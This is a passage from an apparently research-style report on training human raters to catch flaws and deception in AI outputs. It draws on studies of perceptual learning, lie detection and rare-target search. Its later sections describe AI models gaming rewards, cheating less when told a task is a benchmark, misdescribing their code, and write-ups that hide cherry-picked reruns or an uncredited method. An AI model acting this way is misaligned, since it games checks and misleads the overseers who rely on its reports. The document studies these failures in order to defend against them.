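The hip study's one direct comparison, between 320 images seen twice and 640 seen once, showed no benefit from variety. Sha and colleagues interpret the study as evidence that variety helps, but people who saw more images usually got more practice too. Repetition seems to do little harm with images, but it is riskier with text, which is easier to remember. A rater who recalls that the answer about the bridge was wrong doesn't have to look for the flaw again. It is safer to repeat the type of flaw in new text, and seeding makes such variants easy to produce.

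### How hard the examples should be

After four days of practice, Sha's participants still couldn't detect the subtlest tumours. On new images, they flagged 66% of the most obvious tumours, but they flagged the subtlest tumours no more often than healthy images (41% for both). A few hours of practice may therefore not be enough to teach raters to catch the flaws that nearly everyone misses.

A practice set should include easy and moderately hard flaws as well as hard ones, because people may learn less from hard examples alone. Chen and colleagues expected practice on only hard examples to work, since artificial neural networks often learn faster that way. They picked 62 images that between 5% and 75% of an earlier group had judged correctly, and showed them to new participants four times. The new participants practised more than the earlier group, who had seen 200 ordinary images, but did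 worse on the final test. Chen and colleagues suspect that the hard images were too unlike the ones in the test.

Practice can also adapt to each learner's mistakes. DiGirolamo and colleagues used a program that chose when to repeat a category based on how quickly and accurately the learner had judged it. It retired a category after three correct answers in a row, each within a time limit. They didn't compare this with a fixed order, so the benefit is uncertain, but a similar rule would at least stop raters from spending time on flaws they already catch.

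### One item or two at a time

Seeing a flawed answer beside a sound one should make the difference stand out. Marris and colleagues compared this method with single-item practice on the difficult task of grading how much fat a liver contained, from 1 to 7, using ultrasound images. There is no objective measure of this, so they used the average grade from five experts as the right answer and dropped any liver that an expert had graded more than one point away from that average.

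In the first experiment, 90 people without medical training graded 400 livers, one at a time, over four sessions. They saw the correct grade after each judgment. In the second, 71 people saw two livers side by side, were told the two grades, and decided which liver had which grade. The comparisons became harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake. Both groups graded single livers in the same test before and after practice.

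Single-item practice reduced people's average error by about 0.7 of a grade, to 1.2, while side-by-side practice reduced it by about 0.3, to 1.5. The experts' average error was about 0.75, so the first group closed about 60% of the gap between themselves and the experts, and the second group about 30%. The effect sizes were d = 1.44 for single-item practice and d = 0.77 for side-by-side practice. Here d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's improvements, and is unrelated to d′.

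The comparison was slightly unfair to side-by-side practice, because that group practised choosing between livers but was tested on grading them, and saw only half as many images of each liver during practice. In Sha's study, people who practised on pairs did improve at judging single images. It is probably safest to make practice resemble the work, so raters who compare two answers for RLHF should practise on pairs, and those who flag or pass single answers should practise on single answers.

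Most of the improvement came early. In the first experiment, the average error over the last 20 images of each session fell from 1.36 in the first session to 1.16 in the second, 1.11 in the third and 1.07 in the fourth. The third and fourth sessions brought little improvement that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

### What to tell raters after they answer

Feedback can be just the word "wrong", or it can point to the flaw and explain it. Since neither group had reached the experts' level, Marris and colleagues asked the experts what they looked at and used the answers to design a third experiment. They divided 200 people into four groups, and each person practised on 90 livers in a single session. One group saw annotated feedback, with arrows, circles and short descriptions of three features, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels. Another practised in steps,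 learning to use one feature before adding the next. The third group got both the annotations and the steps, and the fourth got neither.

Trainees improved, but neither the annotations nor the steps made a detectable difference, even together. At the end, trainees' average error was 1.45 grades, still about twice that of the experts.

Marris and colleagues questioned the experts further and found that they had been reasoning from background knowledge. An expert might notice from the look of the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's amplification too high, and then interpret the rest of the image differently. The same cue could mean different things in different images, so three labelled features were a poor substitute for knowing how ultrasound works. The researchers also say the practice may have been too short.

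Marris and colleagues discuss other studies in which annotations helped. When Frank and colleagues marked the position of the lesion in mammograms, people learned better and retained more. Johnston and colleagues found that annotations helped people learn to recognise appendicitis in scans and apply the skill to new ones. Miyatsu and colleagues studied a natural-science category and found that descriptions of features helped only when linked to the relevant part of the picture. The lesion and the appendix were each in one place, whereas a liver's grade depended on several features in several places.

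Some flaws in AI outputs, such as a wrong figure or a loop that runs once too often, are in one place, so highlighting them should help. Other flaws require knowledge of the subject. To see that a statistical test doesn't suit the data, raters have to know what the test assumes, and highlighting a sentence won't teach them that. For flaws like these, the organiser probably needs to teach the subject or find raters who already know it.

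Checklists are another common suggestion. Radiology teachers often use a close equivalent, telling students to inspect the parts of an image in a fixed order. Waite and colleagues describe two studies in which students trained this way looked at more of the image but were no better at interpreting it, and a third in which such training helped physician assistants find lung nodules. A checklist could likewise make raters read more of an answer without catching more flaws.

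Waite and colleagues also distinguish three ways a radiologist can miss an abnormality, and this distinction could make feedback to raters more precise. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, they look too briefly to identify it. In a decision error, they look long enough but dismiss it. Similarly, a rater who misses a misquoted study may never have opened it, may have skimmed past the relevant sentence, or may have read the sentence and thought the difference unimportant. The first rater needs a reminder to check, the second needs practice comparing claims with sources, and the third needs a clearer rule about what counts as a flaw. Click records and a short written reason from the rater would often show which error occurred.

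### How long the skill lasts

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tested people again after a break. Fifteen novices spent about nine hours over nine sessions judging almost 6,500 mammograms. They saw each one only briefly and received feedback only on whether it was normal. Some of the abnormal images showed a tumour, while others showed no visible tumour because the cancer was in the other breast or appeared only years later.

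| Measure | Before practice | After practice | 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| c | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |

The rise in d′ was too small to be statistically reliable for the whole group, but it was reliable among the nine people whose scores had tended to rise during practice. Their d′ went up by 0.21, but by the last test it was only 0.07 above its starting level. Selecting people who improved makes the result less convincing, although the researchers found no such gain when they split simulated random guessers in the same way.

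The change in c was clearer and lasted longer than the gain in d′. Participants became more willing to call an image abnormal, and most of that shift remained a week or more later, when the gain in d′ had disappeared.

Raters' skills may last longer than this. Raat and colleagues see the loss as a sign that people had tuned their vision to the texture of mammograms, which takes regular exposure to maintain. They would expect people to retain an explicit strategy, and much of what a rater learns is strategy, such as opening the source before accepting a number. Still, a skill measured on the last day of a course may not last another month.

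### Practice on AI-generated faces and text

The clearest figures on training people to judge AI outputs come from pictures of faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people, including some super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Before the test, 290 of the participants received about five minutes of training on faults that a face generator may leave behind, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the examples again.

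In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. A hit means they said a generated face was not real.

| Group | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

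Training changed both d′ and c. Untrained ordinary participants had a negative d′ because they found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones. Those who were trained caught many more of the generated faces, but their d′ rose only to about zero, so they still could not tell the two kinds apart.

In a second experiment, participants saw a real and a generated face together and chose which was generated, so a greater readiness to answer "generated" couldn't improve anyone's score. Trained participants still did better, but the differences were smaller. For ordinary participants, d′ was −0.09 with training and −0.32 without. For super-recognisers, it was 0.58 with training and 0.18 without. Training therefore seems to have improved people's skill a little, but there is some doubt because the researchers recruited the trained groups separately instead of assigning people to training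 at random. Trained people also took much longer over each face in the first experiment, so part of the gain may have come from taking more care.

Such cues also go out of date. The middle tooth is a fault of StyleGAN3, the program that made the faces, and a better generator may not have it. Gray and colleagues cite similar research on passport photos that blend two people's faces. Training worked when the photos still had blurred hair and jawlines, but not in a study that removed those traces. With text, a rater might learn that a chatbot's invented references tend to have bland titles, and then the next model might invent more convincing ones. Looking up the reference works whichever model wrote it. Gray and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasted, but they mention a study by Seabrooke and colleagues in which training on generated faces still helped at least 20 days later.

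Some evidence also comes from text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In each pair, a person had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4o the other, and participants tried to pick the human one. A randomly selected group learned the answer after each pair, without hints about what to look for, and the rest got no feedback until the end.

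Feedback made people more accurate and better at judging how far to trust their own answers. Without it, they made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. This matters for raters too, because an organiser who seeks second opinions only on doubtful cases will miss confident mistakes. But the benefits of feedback might not extend to finding flaws, since style may reveal who wrote a passage without revealing whether it is wrong.

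### Lessons about chatbots' mistakes

Giving raters a page to read would be cheaper than having them practise with feedback. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a random group of students in their last year of high school a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not reduce this, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations. If those who read the text accepted as many wrong recommendations as the other students and rejected more correct ones, their d′ was lower.

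In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) combined explanation with practice in a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and discussed common problems in answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result, and revised the prompt if necessary.

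Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils weren't told that half of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers. Pupils from the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After using a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their own final answers were also slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

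The workshop's effect on pupils' ability to recognise weak prompts was less certain. Pupils who attended accepted 52% of the weak prompts and 74% of the good ones, while the others accepted 67% and 79%. The average d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act when they noticed a problem. That would also be useful for raters, because having doubts about an output helps little unless they then check the source.

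Of these studies, this one is the closest to the work of raters, but its design limits what it can establish. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which came only two days later. The pupils were also not paid raters. The workshop didn't give them the correct answer immediately after each judgment, so the study can't show how well such feedback works on chatbot answers.

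Everyday work with an AI assistant does not seem to replace practice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants were more accurate while a chatbot helped them judge possible misinformation. When they judged items alone afterwards, their accuracy fell steadily over the four-week study. The researchers suspect that people came to depend on the chatbot or were tired. Whatever the reason, raters should make their own judgment during practice before they see anyone else's.

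### A sample module

The following module is inferred from this evidence, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. It teaches raters to notice when an AI answer cites a source that does not support its claim. For example, an answer might state that new bus lanes have cut journey times by 12%, when the cited report only forecasts that cut.

The module begins with a 20-minute lesson on why models make this mistake and how to check for it. Raters learn to find the claim, open the source, and compare the two on what happened, to whom, and under what conditions. The module includes this background because of the liver study, and because a method of checking should remain useful when models' habits change.

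Raters then practise on short answers, each with one citation and the relevant page of the source. They decide whether the answer is flawed, mark the words at fault, and state how sure they are. They see the correct verdict only after this, along with a one-line explanation and the claim and matching source sentence highlighted side by side. If they missed the flaw, the program also shows whether they had opened the source.

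Half of the answers are flawed, and the flaws range from fairly obvious to subtle. This share is good for learning, but it may make raters flag too often when flaws are rare. Each flawed answer has a sound version in which the claim matches the source, much as each broken hip was paired with the same patient's healthy one. A rater sees only one of the two versions, so raters can't succeed by remembering the topic. The flaws belong to a few kinds, such as presenting a forecast as a result or applying a finding about one group to everyone. A kind of flaw appears less often once the rater has caught it three times in a row.

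| Day | Activity | Items | Time at two minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test without feedback, then the lesson | 40 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2 to 5 | Practice with feedback | 25 a day | 50 minutes a day |
| 6 | Test on new items, without feedback | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 27 | Another test on new items | 40 | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The 100 practice items are a compromise between practice and time. A novice can judge a hip X-ray in about three seconds, so 1,120 of them fit into less than an hour. At two minutes each, the same number of cited claims would take 37 hours. A shorter course may still work, since most of the improvement in the liver study came in the first session, which had 100 images. But raters may learn more slowly from text, so the test on day 6 checks whether 100 items were enough.

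For code, the rater gets a short function and a description of what it should do. For example, a function meant to average the last seven days of sales might include eight. A rater who thinks the code is flawed has to write an input that makes it fail, and run it. The feedback then highlights the faulty line and supplies an input that exposes the error. This version is only for people who can already program, because four days is too short to learn a programming language.

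After the course, raters keep practising on about five new items a week, which takes ten minutes. The mammogram study suggests that even a gap of about a week may be too long for some skills, though nobody has worked out the right interval for text. The new items should come from the model whose outputs the raters currently judge and include flaws that raters recently missed.

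## Teaching raters to detect deception

Raters who practise with feedback learn to recognise flaws like those they have already seen. This works when the flaws in new outputs resemble those in the practice set. Deceptive outputs may not resemble them, because training a model on raters' judgments can reinforce the outputs that get past raters, which are the ones without the signs they have learned to notice.

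### Signs that disappear

Suppose a model produces 100 deceptive outputs, and half of them contain a telltale sign, such as a vague phrase where a number should be. Raters who know the sign catch 80% of the outputs that contain it and 20% of the others, or 50 in all. The developer then trains the next model to write like the 50 outputs that passed. Since 10 of those contain the sign, it appears in only 20% of the new model's deceptive outputs, and equally skilled raters catch 32% of them. After another round, the sign is in about 6% of the deceptive outputs, and the raters catch about 24%.

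Real training is more complicated because it also rewards honest outputs. If raters catch enough deception, honesty may become the easier way to earn a high score. The danger is greatest when a model can remove the sign raters look for more easily than it can stop deceiving. The programs that Wen and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since after RLHF they failed in fewer of the ways people usually check for.

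Some deceptive outputs show no visible sign of deception. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher who writes as peralice described testing an Anthropic model on tasks that offer an easy way to cheat. Peralice skimmed the attempts that the grader had marked as cheating and, relying on the model's account of them, assumed that the grader had bugs. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference changed what the solutions did. Nothing in the descriptions showed that the numbers were wrong, so only checking the code could reveal the discrepancy.

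On one task, the model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark. Peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, practice items collected from obvious tests will contain less deception than raters meet at work, and perhaps different kinds.

### How well people detect lies

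Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge each other's honesty. In a typical experiment, some participants tell truths and lies, and strangers try to say which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges with no training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If a hit means calling a lie a lie, these averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about 0.2.

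Bond and DePaulo are reluctant to call people's ability to detect lies trivial because, relative to how much judges differ from one another, the average is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists have measured. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help an organiser much, because a rater with a d′ of 0.2 still misses about half of the lies. Experience doesn't seem to help either, as the National Communication Association notes that police officers do no better than college students.

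People may be poor at detecting lies partly because they misjudge what lying looks like. Bond and DePaulo argue that people expect a liar to be anxious and ashamed, although most people lie easily and feel little guilt, so judges believe calm liars and doubt nervous people who are telling the truth. Raters may have similar expectations about text, for example that a writer with something to hide will sound evasive, but a model can state a falsehood as smoothly as a fact.

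The judges also showed truth bias, a tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine has long argued that this makes measured accuracy depend on the share of lies. If p is that share, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

With Bond and DePaulo's averages, H is 0.47 and F is 0.39. The table assumes that both stay the same as the share of lies changes.

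| Share of lies | Overall accuracy | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 92% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% |
| 2% | 61% | 2% |

The judge appears to improve as lies become rarer, even though the judge's ability hasn't changed. With 20 deceptive outputs among 1,000, the judge would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 382 of the 980 honest ones. Truth bias makes sense in daily life, where most statements are honest and checking each one would be exhausting. It suits raters much less well, because developers pay them to find the deceptive outputs.

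### Better judgment or more suspicion

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared people trained to detect deception with an untrained group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations (g = 0.33), a small to medium effect. The benefit varied considerably with the content of the training.

| What the training taught | Studies | Gain in accuracy (g) |
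|---|---|---|
| Only whether each judgment was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Cues in behaviour or voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what the person said | 7 | 0.65 |

Feedback alone had the smallest effect, which was indistinguishable from zero when Hauch and colleagues excluded one unusually successful study. Novices reading X-rays, by contrast, learned a great deal from being told whether they were right. This may be because broken hips look more alike than different people's lies do. Hauch and colleagues point out that feedback on a verdict doesn't tell people which cues they should have used, but this seems less likely to explain the difference, since novices learned to spot hip fractures without much explanation either.

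Courses of 20 minutes or less had no detectable effect, while longer ones produced gains of 0.4 to 0.5. Published studies reported larger gains than unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so the published literature may overstate the true benefit.

Eleven of the studies reported accuracy on truths and lies separately. Training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 and on truths by only 0.06, which could easily be zero. If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have become worse at recognising truths. They caught more lies without accusing more honest people, so their ability to tell lies from truths (d′) improved.

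Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, is more pessimistic. He cites figures showing that training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55%, while accuracy on truths fell from 58% to 56%. A rough calculation from these figures shows sensitivity (d′) rising from about 0.2 to about 0.3 and response bias (c) falling from about 0.1 to zero. Both changes are small, and the trained judges still perform close to chance.

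Even a genuine gain may not come from what the course taught. People who have just taken a course know that the experimenter expects them to do well, and may pay more attention. To separate this effect from that of the teaching, Levine and colleagues ran a series of experiments, published in 2005, that included a group given bogus training in cues that have nothing to do with lying. All the judges watched recordings of two people, each of whom told four truths and four lies.

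In the first experiment, the real course taught four cues that earlier research had linked to deception. The people who took it did worst, and people given bogus training did better than those with no training. The researchers then measured the behaviour in the recordings and found that, for three of the four cues, the two speakers showed the supposed signs of lying more often when they were telling the truth, or the supposed signs of honesty more often when they were lying.

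The researchers next wrote a course around the cues that did distinguish truths from lies in those recordings. Accuracy was 50% without training, 56% after the bogus course and 58% after the real one. The bogus course therefore produced three-quarters of the real course's apparent benefit, even though the real course was tailored to the test. Both courses also led people to call more statements lies. Jordan and colleagues (2019) likewise found that a course on reading fleeting facial expressions was no better than a bogus course or none.

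An organiser can use the same control by giving one group of raters the real course and another an equally long, plausible lesson with no useful content, such as a history of chatbots with a reminder to stay alert. If both groups improve equally, the content of the real course isn't causing the improvement, and a short reminder before each session would be cheaper.

### Whether a text can give a lie away

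Most raters see only text, so wording matters more to them than faces and voices. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) looked for signs of deception in writing alone. They asked people to argue for a given statement in German or English and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. In the later data collections, writers reported their beliefs before and after writing, because writing an argument can change a person's mind.

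The researchers then tested the cues that earlier work associates with lying, which include shorter texts, fewer concrete details and fewer uses of "I". None had more than a negligible relationship with deception. In other collections of English texts, some cues were weakly related to deception, but which ones varied by collection. Computer models that performed well on those collections were close to chance on the new ones. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier success came from accidents in how researchers had gathered the texts.

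The study defines deception by the writer's belief, but raters don't need to know what a model believes. They can safely approve an insincere argument for a true claim. More important for raters, insincerity left no consistent trace in the writing style, so training them to recognize a deceptive style would not have helped.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, combined results from 3,653 computer models drawn from 25 years of research and found a higher average accuracy. The models averaged 74.4% when half the statements were lies, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3 for a detector with no bias. Predicted accuracy was 83.6% when 90% of the items in a dataset belonged to one class, but a program that always chose the more common class would have scored 90%. Accuracy was also about five percentage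 points lower when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling at 70–75%, because very different methods all end up near it. They also blame the data, since only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth someone could verify, and over 40% of them dealt with fake reviews. More advanced models had brought little improvement, but the language models in the review are now old. The ceiling is best read as a description of past research, not as proof that better data or newer models wouldn't exceed it.

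There is reasonable evidence that some content cues help. In one method that relies on people instead of computer models, a trained reader scores a statement for features such as logical structure and remembered detail. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of such methods at about 70%. Another method makes the interview mentally harder, which raises accuracy from 56% to 71%. In training studies, courses on content produced the largest gains. Courses that taught signs of truthfulness all used content cues, and they improved accuracy on truths by 0.78, which more suspicion could not have done. Their gain on lies was smaller and much less certain.

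Levine replies that cues that look powerful within a single study look much weaker across many studies. In the average experiment, the available cues together could classify about 68% of statements correctly, but a cue that was useful in one experiment was often useless in the next. A 1981 review estimated the effect of lying on vocal pitch at 2.26 standard deviations; by 2003, with more studies, the estimate was 0.21. The amount of detail in a statement has held up better than most cues. Across 24 studies, liars gave fewer details by 0.30 standard deviations, but a judge relying on that difference would classify only about 56% of statements correctly.

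Content cues probably help a little with stories that people tell about their own lives, but the reasons they work on people are unlikely to apply to AI outputs. According to one theory, someone who remembers a real event can describe it more richly than someone who is inventing it. According to another, liars avoid details that others could check. A language model can produce any number of names, dates and figures about an event that never happened, as the chatbot did when it described a nonexistent summit in Brussels. Raters who learned to treat detail as a sign of honesty would accept more fabrications.

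Judges who only note whether a statement contains verifiable details identify liars with only about 60% accuracy. Raters can also check whether those details are true, which seems worth doing.

### Training in checking

Levine himself recommends looking for evidence instead of watching for signs. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes this as an active strategy that relies on motives, evidence and confessions. For a rater, the motive is whatever would have earned the model a good score. If an agent gets credit for passing tests, its claims about tests are the ones to check first. The evidence includes sources, test results and logs of what the agent did. An agent's working notes occasionally contain something close to a confession.

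Levine describes a trial, published by Ormerod and Dando in 2014, that compared looking for behavioural cues with checking what people say. Security agents at international airports spent two weeks learning either to spot suspicious behaviour or to question passengers about what they said. The experimenters then sent mock passengers with false stories through security. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, and agents who asked questions caught about two-thirds. These are hit rates, so part of the difference could reflect how readily each group accused people. But it is hard to explain so large a gap that way alone, unless the agents who asked questions accused passengers almost at random.

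Checks also have an advantage over cues when a model is learning from the raters, because the model can drop a vague phrase and keep the false claim behind it. If raters compare the claim with a log, the simplest way to pass is to make the claim accurate. This only works if the agent can't edit the log, so the system that runs the agent should record it. The checks should also vary. If raters always open the test results and never the list of changed files, training may favour outputs that mislead about the files.

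None of these experiments trained raters on outputs from a model that had learned to mislead them. The liars were people, the mock passengers were following a researcher's plan, and the computer models mostly judged human writing. The case for teaching raters to check claims is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one, because a false claim about a log will not match the log, however well the model writes. An organiser could test it by giving one group a course on cues, another a course on checking and a third a bogus course. All three groups would then judge outputs from a model that none had practised on. If they had practised on the same model, they might succeed by recognising its habits, much as the judges in Levine's last course learned the habits of two speakers.

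Teaching people to check doesn't guarantee that they will. *Translating theory into practice*, an evaluation of a workshop for detectives, found that the techniques helped distinguish liars from truth tellers when the detectives used them. But the detectives often believed they had used a technique when they hadn't used it as taught. An organiser should therefore record which files raters open instead of asking them afterwards what they checked.

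### A research report that overstates its results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, shows what such checking involves. The researchers gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the work of an AI researcher. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Its task was to invent a method of further training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen.

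Neither model came close, but their write-ups implied success. Both had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. The logs indicate that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them.

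The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that they drew on existing work. Owen and Bye observe that this was not directly untrue. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded the improvement from reruns, the figure was 15%. They say it is unclear how much the models were deliberately cheating and how much they were confused, but a rater would have to flag the write-ups in either case.

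Repeated runs mislead when only the best one is reported. As a simplified example, suppose the existing method scores 60 on average, and luck varies the score of each run with a standard deviation of 1. An agent invents a method that makes no difference, runs it ten times, and reports the best run. On average, that run scores about 61.5. The chance that at least one of the ten beats 61 is about 82%, so the agent will usually have an improvement to report. The existing method would look just as good if it also had ten tries.

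Suppose a rater receives the agent's report, the code and the log. The report is clearly and confidently written, and every figure in it is accurate.

| Statement in the report | What the rater opens | What the rater finds |
|---|---|---|
| "The new method scores 61.5, compared with 60 for the existing one." | The list of all training runs | Ten nearly identical runs that average 60.1 |
| "We introduce a new way of weighting examples." | The agent's notes and the original code | The notes name a published method as the starting point |
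| "The weighting helps the model learn from rare examples." | A run with the weighting switched off | The same score |
| Nothing about speed | The start and end times of the runs | Each run takes twice as long as before |

The most serious flaw in the report is what the agent left out, so a rater who looks only for wrong figures will pass the report. Raters may be more likely to catch the omission if they first open the log, write one line about what the agent did and what resulted, and only then read the report. A missing fact is easier to notice when the rater has just written it down. None of these studies tried this order, but an organiser could easily compare it with the usual one, in which raters read the report first.

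The rater's comment should identify the omission and its effect, as in "61.5 is the best of ten runs; on average there is no improvement." Practice sets should pair each such report with a sound version that discloses the ten runs and states the average. Some sound reports should also describe runs that the agent repeated for a good reason, such as measuring how much results vary by chance. Otherwise raters may learn to flag any mention of reruns instead of checking how the report uses them.

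Sometimes the evidence is outside the agent's account of its work. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method, known as SDPO, in its training data. Astra based its solution on part of that method but never mentioned it. The researchers noticed that it had searched the code for "SDPO". A rater who knew nothing about the field would have seen nothing odd in that search, so raters who check research reports need to know the subject as well as the procedure.

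Deciding whether a success is legitimate can greatly change the result of an evaluation. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

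Raters need to learn which claims to check first, because a single research project can produce thousands of pages of logs and checking everything would take too long. A useful exercise is to give them a report and ask which statement, if false or incomplete, would most change its conclusion. In the example above, that statement is the score of 61.5, which the rater can check in a few minutes by counting the runs.

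## Why raters miss flaws that are rare

A rater who has learned to check an agent's claims will usually find that they are true. After fifty checks that turn up nothing, the rater may start to skip some, or may notice an odd figure and assume there is a good reason for it. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment that made the effect well known. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of items containing a target in a visual search task from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

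Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that qualified radiologists and airport screeners, despite their training, also miss more targets when targets are rare.

How often each kind of target appears seems to matter too. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the gap may come from practice, since players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items look like. Still, raters may have the same trouble with rare flaws. If 2% of a model's answers are flawed and the flaws fall into 20 equally common types, each type appears in only 0.1% of answers.

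### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect with two thresholds. One is the criterion for calling an item a target. The other is the quitting threshold, which determines how long a person searches before deciding that no target is present. Varying prevalence changed people's criterion and the time they took to answer that no target was present, but not their sensitivity (d′) or the time they took to report a target.

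A high criterion leads raters to make decision errors. For example, a rater might notice that a summary gives a different sample size from the source but dismiss the difference as a rounding error. A low quitting threshold leads to search errors, such as never opening the source.

Early quitting can also distort the measurements. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 flags 84% of flawed answers and 16% of sound ones. If the rater starts to check only every other answer and passes the rest unread, the two rates halve to 42% and 8%. The d′ then falls to about 1.2 and the c rises to about 0.8. The rater appears less skilled and more reluctant to flag answers, but still judges the answers they read exactly as before. More practice at spotting flaws would therefore not address the problem, which is that the rater is skipping answers.

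Quitting can't explain every case. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found the effect even when people watched a continuously changing display, which has no separate items to give up on. A rater who follows an agent's work live may be in the same position. Other misses happen because people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times begin to press the key too soon. A button for correcting the last answer would be a simple precaution, although these slips don't explain the effect in general.

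### The evidence from 29 publications

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a medium prevalence of 40–60% with a low one, usually 2–5%. People's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, a very large effect (g = −1.80, calculated as medium minus low). This standard deviation mainly reflects how much people differ from one another, so the figure can't simply be added to a rater's c.

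The measured difference in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations, and the true difference could easily be zero. On average, people told targets from other items about as well at low prevalence as at higher prevalence, but they demanded more evidence before calling something a target. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in the size of this shift. They expect 95% of future studies to find a shift between 0.10 and 3.50 standard deviations, so its direction is much more predictable than its size.

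The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The shift also grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten-percentage-point drop in prevalence.

The true average may well be smaller than 1.80, though it is hard to believe that it is zero. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, but Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the likelier cause. They also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects they identified.

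Giving feedback in batches, for example at the end of each day, might avoid the problem. The meta-analysis found no sign that summaries after each block of items made people more cautious, but this result comes from six estimates in a single publication, so the question is still open.

### When rare flaws make raters stricter

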